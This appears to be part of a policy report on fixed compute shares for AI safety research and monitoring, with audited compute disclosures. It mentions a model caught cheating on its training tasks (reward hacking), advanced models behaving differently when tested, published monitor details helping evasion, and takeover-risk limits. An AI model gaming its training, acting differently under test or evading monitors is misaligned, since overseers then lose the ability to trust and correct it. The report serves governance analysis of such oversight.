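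The 25 percent comes from the unconfirmed figure for nuclear plants' safety spending. The 205 comes from a comparison of disasters. ptd treats the October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which cost about $3 billion to $6 billion, as the most damaging AI attack so far, and assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points on the index. A rise from 169 to 205 would then double the danger 7.2 times, to about 147 times its original level. An attack 147 times as costly as the Binance theft would do $440 billion to $880 billion of damage, a range that includes the $700 billion ptd gives for Chernobyl.

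ptd admits that the doubling rule is heavily simplified, and the threshold depends on it. If danger rose by half with every 5 points instead of doubling, an attack as costly as Chernobyl would not be likely until a score of about 228 to 236. By then AI would already have overtaken top experts, so a commitment that took effect at that score would come too late. The starting point is also doubtful. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that most steps in the theft needed no AI.

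ptd doesn't think 25 percent is enough, and calls it a "bad joke" beside plans that would hold research to less than a fifth of compute. The aim is a commitment that companies might actually accept and that would set a precedent for stricter ones.

### The AI Futures Project's floors and caps

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, wants to slow progress at the frontier. In August 2026 it proposed that the US government require developers to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5 percent for improving capabilities. The safety floor would start at about 5 percent, low enough that little would go wrong if companies secretly spent all of it on capabilities. Auditors would raise the floor once the rules seemed to be producing safety research. The group also recommends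 trying floors of 5 to 20 percent before any slowdown.

In November, Dean and Larsen of the same group published an example of how a company's compute might change under a cap on capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4% | 11% |
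| Idle | 7% | 7% |

(The columns add up to 98 and 99 percent. The rest appears to be customer traffic that the company also trains on, which counts towards capabilities.)

The classifiers' share nearly triples, but only because the company serves more customers. In both columns, classifiers use about 21 percent as much compute as serving does, so the company would check each request no more closely than before. The figures are illustrative, and Dean and Larsen say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the plan.

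An overhead of 21 percent is higher than most measured overheads. It is close to the figures for Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers and OpenAI's peak during launches, but Anthropic now reports about 1 percent for its weapons classifiers. At 1 percent, classifiers would take 0.2 percent of all compute before the change and 0.5 percent after it. The example also defines safeguard classifiers as monitors that check for misuse, so it isn't clear where monitors for the company's own agents would be counted.

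The next table applies the proposals to a developer with Anthropic's compute bill of about $40 billion a year, assuming two thirds of it goes to R&D.

| Commitment | Share | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety research, July 2026 estimate | 6% of R&D compute | $1.6bn |
| AI Futures Project, starting floor | 5% of all compute | $2bn |
| Dean and Larsen's classifiers after the change | 11% of all compute | $4.4bn |
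| Bengio and colleagues | a third of R&D | $8.9bn |
| ptd | 25% of all compute | $10bn |
| AI Futures Project, later floor | 25% of all compute | $10bn |

The figure for Bengio and colleagues leaves out wages, which their proposal would include. To meet the starting floor of 5 percent, Anthropic would have to spend only a little more than it already does by its own strict count, but it would have to publish much more of the work.

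### Do industrial percentages carry over?

Applying a percentage from a refinery or a reactor to an AI budget assumes that both cover the same kind of spending. The textbook range for chemical plants, 2 to 12 percent, would come to $0.8 billion to $4.8 billion a year on Anthropic's compute bill. But that range covers all the gauges, valves and computers that keep a plant running. The nearest equivalent at an AI developer would include two things that developers don't count as safety monitoring: the displays that show engineers whether a training run is going well and the software that restarts failed chips.

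The nuclear figure of 20 to 30 percent is plausible only if it counts safety in the broadest sense. It might therefore be a fair comparison for an AI developer's whole safety budget, but not for its spending on monitoring.

Industrial shares are also shares of construction costs, whereas most of an AI developer's monitoring costs recur every year. Suppose a nuclear station costs $6 billion to build, with 25 percent of that spent on safety. It then runs for 40 years at $413 million a year, with 10 percent spent on safety. Over its lifetime, the station would cost $22.5 billion, of which 14 percent would be spent on safety. An AI developer that applied the 25 percent figure to its compute bill every year would spend a much larger share than the station would over its lifetime.

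Engineers can also say in advance what a plant needs to measure. For example, a tank overflows when its level gets too high, so they fit a level gauge. AI developers can do the same for some harms. They know roughly what a request for help with a biological weapon looks like, and can test a classifier with invented requests. For other harms, nobody knows what to measure. Bengio and colleagues describe AI models' decision-making as opaque, and risk assessment for frontier models as an open problem. They add that unexpected abilities are often discovered only after release, and that advanced models may behave differently when tested.

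This difference could justify spending either more or less than industry does. Buying many more monitors makes little sense if nobody knows what they should look for, but spending more on finding out does. Better knowledge can also save money elsewhere. As Bengio and colleagues point out, developers need large safety margins while their tests can't reliably rule out dangerous abilities, and better tests would let them use smaller margins. Chemical companies similarly replaced oversized coolers with more precise control.

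Software has one clear cost advantage over gauges: a developer can copy it for nothing, while a company that builds ten refineries needs ten sets of gauges. If a classifier costs $50 million to develop and adds 1 percent to the cost of serving customers, a developer that spends $1 billion on serving pays a total of 6 percent of that amount for the classifier, and one that spends $10 billion pays 1.5 percent. On this reasoning, an AI developer's monitoring share should fall as the developer grows, much faster than the share for instruments falls in larger chemical plants.

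But copies of a classifier all have the same weaknesses. Unlike a stuck gauge, which endangers one tank, a wording that gets past a classifier works everywhere the developer uses that classifier, and attackers can also copy the wording for free. Developers do save money by copying classifiers, but they should expect to spend some of the savings on finding and fixing weaknesses.

Because of these differences, none of the industrial percentages is a suitable target for an AI developer. Industry's methods for deciding what to buy are more useful. Engineers can start from a tolerable accident rate and work out how reliable a shutdown system must be, without knowing what share of the plant's cost it will take. An AI developer could do the same with a tolerable miss rate for its monitors, at least for harms it can test for.

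### The case for a fixed share

The best argument for a fixed share is that competition discourages developers from spending on safety. Suppose two developers know that extra checks would slow their agents, and that either would lose $1 billion of sales to the other if it added the checks alone. Each has a reason to wait, even if both would prefer that both add them, and a legal minimum for both removes that reason.

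A voluntary pledge offers much less protection, as OpenAI's did when the team needed chips that other teams also wanted. A legal floor, however, doesn't reach developers in other countries. The AI Futures Project accepts this disadvantage for American companies because it estimates that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if American ones stopped completely. If they could catch up sooner, the argument from competition also applies between countries.

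A fixed share is also simple. A board member or journalist can understand 20 percent of compute more easily than an estimate of expected loss, and can see whether the share has fallen. This works only if the company states the total, the period and what it counts toward the share.

A common percentage may also be harder for a government to abuse. The AI Futures Project points out that a compute rule would apply to all frontier companies equally, whereas a government could pressure risk assessors to punish a company it disliked, and their bias would be hard to prove. It also expects bribery to be easier to detect under a compute rule. But officials would have to decide which work counted as safety, so they could still favour some companies.

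Gan tested simple rules that keep each share of compute constant and found little disadvantage in committing to a share early. People sometimes object to doing this before knowing how well safety research works. An important exception to Gan's finding is safety research that also advances capabilities, such as training models to follow instructions reliably.

### The case against it

A company can meet a required minimum by relabelling work it already does. If a developer used 6 percent of its R&D compute for safety research and 20 percent for training models to follow instructions, it could report 26 percent as safety research without changing how it uses its compute. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results of all work they count towards the minimum. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety would then pay for the compute and share the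 benefits with its competitors.

A publication requirement might lead researchers to avoid using the company's production code in safety experiments so as not to reveal it, which would make the experiments less relevant. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers appeal to auditors for more. The rule suits monitoring particularly badly because published details of a monitor can help people get past it. A spending floor that covered monitoring would probably have to let auditors inspect that work privately instead of requiring publication.

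A floor can also force a company to waste money. If a developer has only enough safety researchers to make good use of $3 billion of compute a year, a 25 percent floor on a $40 billion compute bill would require it to spend another $7 billion. It might run a larger classifier than it needs or repeat experiments. A regulator could reduce the waste by starting with a low floor, or by letting companies give compute they can't use to outside researchers.

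The waste is a problem if the floor is meant to improve monitoring. It matters less to the AI Futures Project, which mainly wants to slow capabilities research. A chip running a useless safety experiment for a month can't train a more capable model that month, so the 25 percent could achieve much of its purpose even if a lot of the research failed. But this argument is about the pace of AI progress, and it isn't a reason to think that monitoring needs that much compute.

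The objection that a fixed share rewards spending instead of results is harder to answer. When Anthropic cut the cost of its weapons classifiers by a factor of 43, they used a smaller share of compute, with no sign that they had become less effective. Under a minimum share for monitoring alone, such a saving would create a compliance problem unless the developer spent it on other monitoring or was given credit for it.

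Results are difficult to measure, however. IT之家 reported that Anthropic's live checks blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion actions its agents attempted in August 2026, and that its offline monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week. These figures measure activity rather than results, because nobody knows how many actions the checks should have blocked. A fall in blocked actions could mean that the agents behaved better or that the monitor got worse. The share of planted attacks that a monitor catches is a better measure, but it covers only attacks that someone thought to plant. A regulator could reasonably set a minimum budget share for monitoring as a backstop while these measures improve.

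People also object that monitoring can detect harm without preventing it. If the law required 5 percent for monitoring, a developer worried that an agent might delete important files could buy another classifier to watch it. Removing the agent's permission to delete files would be cheaper and more reliable, but it would use no compute and so would not count toward the 5 percent. This objection applies most strongly to a narrow floor for monitors. It is weaker when monitors can block an action before it happens, as live checks do, or when a detected mistake would otherwise be repeated. A broader floor for all safety work would let the developer choose either measure, but it would also make it easier to relabel other spending as safety work.

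A constant share may be wrong at almost every stage. The AI Futures Project criticises its own proposal because a constant limit on research adds most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, when slowing down is least valuable. The group would prefer a limit on risk, set by outside assessors with the same access as employees. Unlike a fixed share, a risk limit could let a company earn permission to move faster by paying for expensive monitors or by choosing designs whose reasoning people can read.

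The group's example limit is a 1 percent chance of AI takeover per company per month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the total chance of takeover would be about 42 percent. The FAA allows aircraft a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, or less than one in a million for a month of continuous flying. The group's example is about 14,000 times higher. The group admits that this risk is enormous but thinks that even this limit might be very hard to meet. It also warns that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a badly run system could displace rules that are harder to game, such as compute floors.

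A trigger is a compromise between a constant share and a full assessment of risk. ptd's 25 percent would apply only from a certain level of capability. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes a trigger based on activities instead. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research were likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded one, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to other uses, such as serving customers and developing applications. A trigger avoids heavy spending before it is needed, but someone has to measure whether a company has reached it, and a company close to it would have a reason to make its models look weaker or its research look less automated.

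### How audited disclosures would work

Almost any rule about shares of compute needs figures that outsiders can trust. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and let independent auditors check the reports. Dean and Larsen describe how this could work in four steps.

The company first logs every job that runs on its chips, including who started it, the type of chip, how long it ran and which model and data it used. The entry for each monitoring job links to the jobs it monitors. For customers who don't allow the company to keep their data, the log records how many tokens the company processed but not the text.

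People and AI models then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company also has to convert hours on different chips into a common unit. Suppose monitoring uses 10 hours on old chips for every 90 hours other work uses on new chips, and a new chip does three times as much computing per hour. Monitoring would take 10 percent of the chip-hours but only 3.6 percent of the computing. Companies often move less demanding jobs to old chips, so a report in raw chip-hours could easily overstate monitoring's share.

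The third step is publication, perhaps every two weeks. A report would give the overall split, the method, the conversion rates between chips, and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of projects, say 30, that the company had classified as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to appear. If a share *m* of that compute really went to capabilities research, the chance that the sample includes at least one mislabelled project is

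1 − (1 − *m*)³⁰

The chance that a report describes at least one mislabelled project is 96 percent if a tenth of the compute is mislabelled and 45 percent if a fiftieth is. A company that cheated a little in every report would probably be exposed within a few months, if readers could recognise a mislabelled project from its description.

In the last step, a third-party auditor verifies the report. Lifland divides this into checking that the jobs the auditor can see match the report, and checking that the company has no other compute. The second part is harder, because a company could rent chips through another firm or do research with a competitor's model. It also matters for monitoring, since a company could run its monitors on the chips auditors know about and switch them off on the rest.

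Dean and Larsen recommend that companies publish the figures first in the safety frameworks required by SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and later in financial disclosures or another channel with real penalties for false statements. Executives could still lie, and staff could mislead executives, but a chief executive who is liable for the figures would have a strong reason to check them.

Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have much more to gain by cheating. With extra measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percentage points of all compute, auditors could easily distinguish a company that used 20 percent for capabilities from one that used 66 percent. But the classifiers in the example take only 4 percent before the change, which is less than the possible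 error. The disclosures would be much better at enforcing a cap on capabilities research than at enforcing a small floor for monitoring.

### Where people disagree about the labels

Much of the work inside an AI company serves more than one purpose, so the measured share depends on how the work is defined. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that companies can't evade by relabelling their work, and that experts would apply in much the same way even when they disagreed about how useful the work was for capabilities. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet both aims, but they reject that definition because it would leave companies no room to do safety research or serve the public.

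When in doubt, they would count an activity as capabilities work, because they consider it worse to miss research that speeds up AI than to include some that doesn't. Dean and Larsen likewise count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also makes models safer. These choices are sensible for a cap on capabilities research, but they would understate what a company spends on safety. If a regulator used the same definition to set a minimum for safety spending, a company could get little credit for a lot of useful safety work.

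Monitoring can be hard to classify as safety or capabilities work. When Anthropic caught a model learning to cheat on its training tasks in February 2026, the monitoring made the model safer, but it also saved compute and helped make the model more useful. Under a strict reading of Dean and Larsen's definition, that monitoring was capabilities work. A classifier that blocks requests for help with weapons is easier to label as safety work, because it adds nothing to what the model can do.

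If the rules prove too difficult to apply, Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping the exemptions for "narrow safety activities", "narrow product development", or both. Without the safety exemption, monitor development and capabilities research could compete for the same capped compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn about a related problem with laws that apply only above a certain development cost or amount of compute. If safety work counts towards the total, a company just below the threshold has a reason to do less of it. With a threshold of $100 million, a company that had already spent $95 million on a model could spend only $5 million on safety work before new obligations began.

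Auditors with limited time would probably look at the largest jobs first. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests this approach for inspectors looking for banned capabilities research, and Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need little compute as negligible. Both approaches are reasonable for limiting capabilities research, which needs a lot of compute. But a probe, a week of attacks on a monitoring system and a team of alert reviewers can be among the most valuable parts of monitoring, and they would barely appear in a compute disclosure because they use almost no compute.

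Outsiders could learn more about monitoring from the pointers in Dean and Larsen's log than from monitoring's share of compute. An auditor could use the pointers to calculate what proportion of a company's agent activity at least one monitor had read. If agents had run for 100,000 hours and monitors had read the records of 25,000, coverage would be 25 percent, whatever the monitors cost. Calculating coverage separately for each type of activity would also have exposed the internal traffic that Anthropic was sampling at 0.2 percent.
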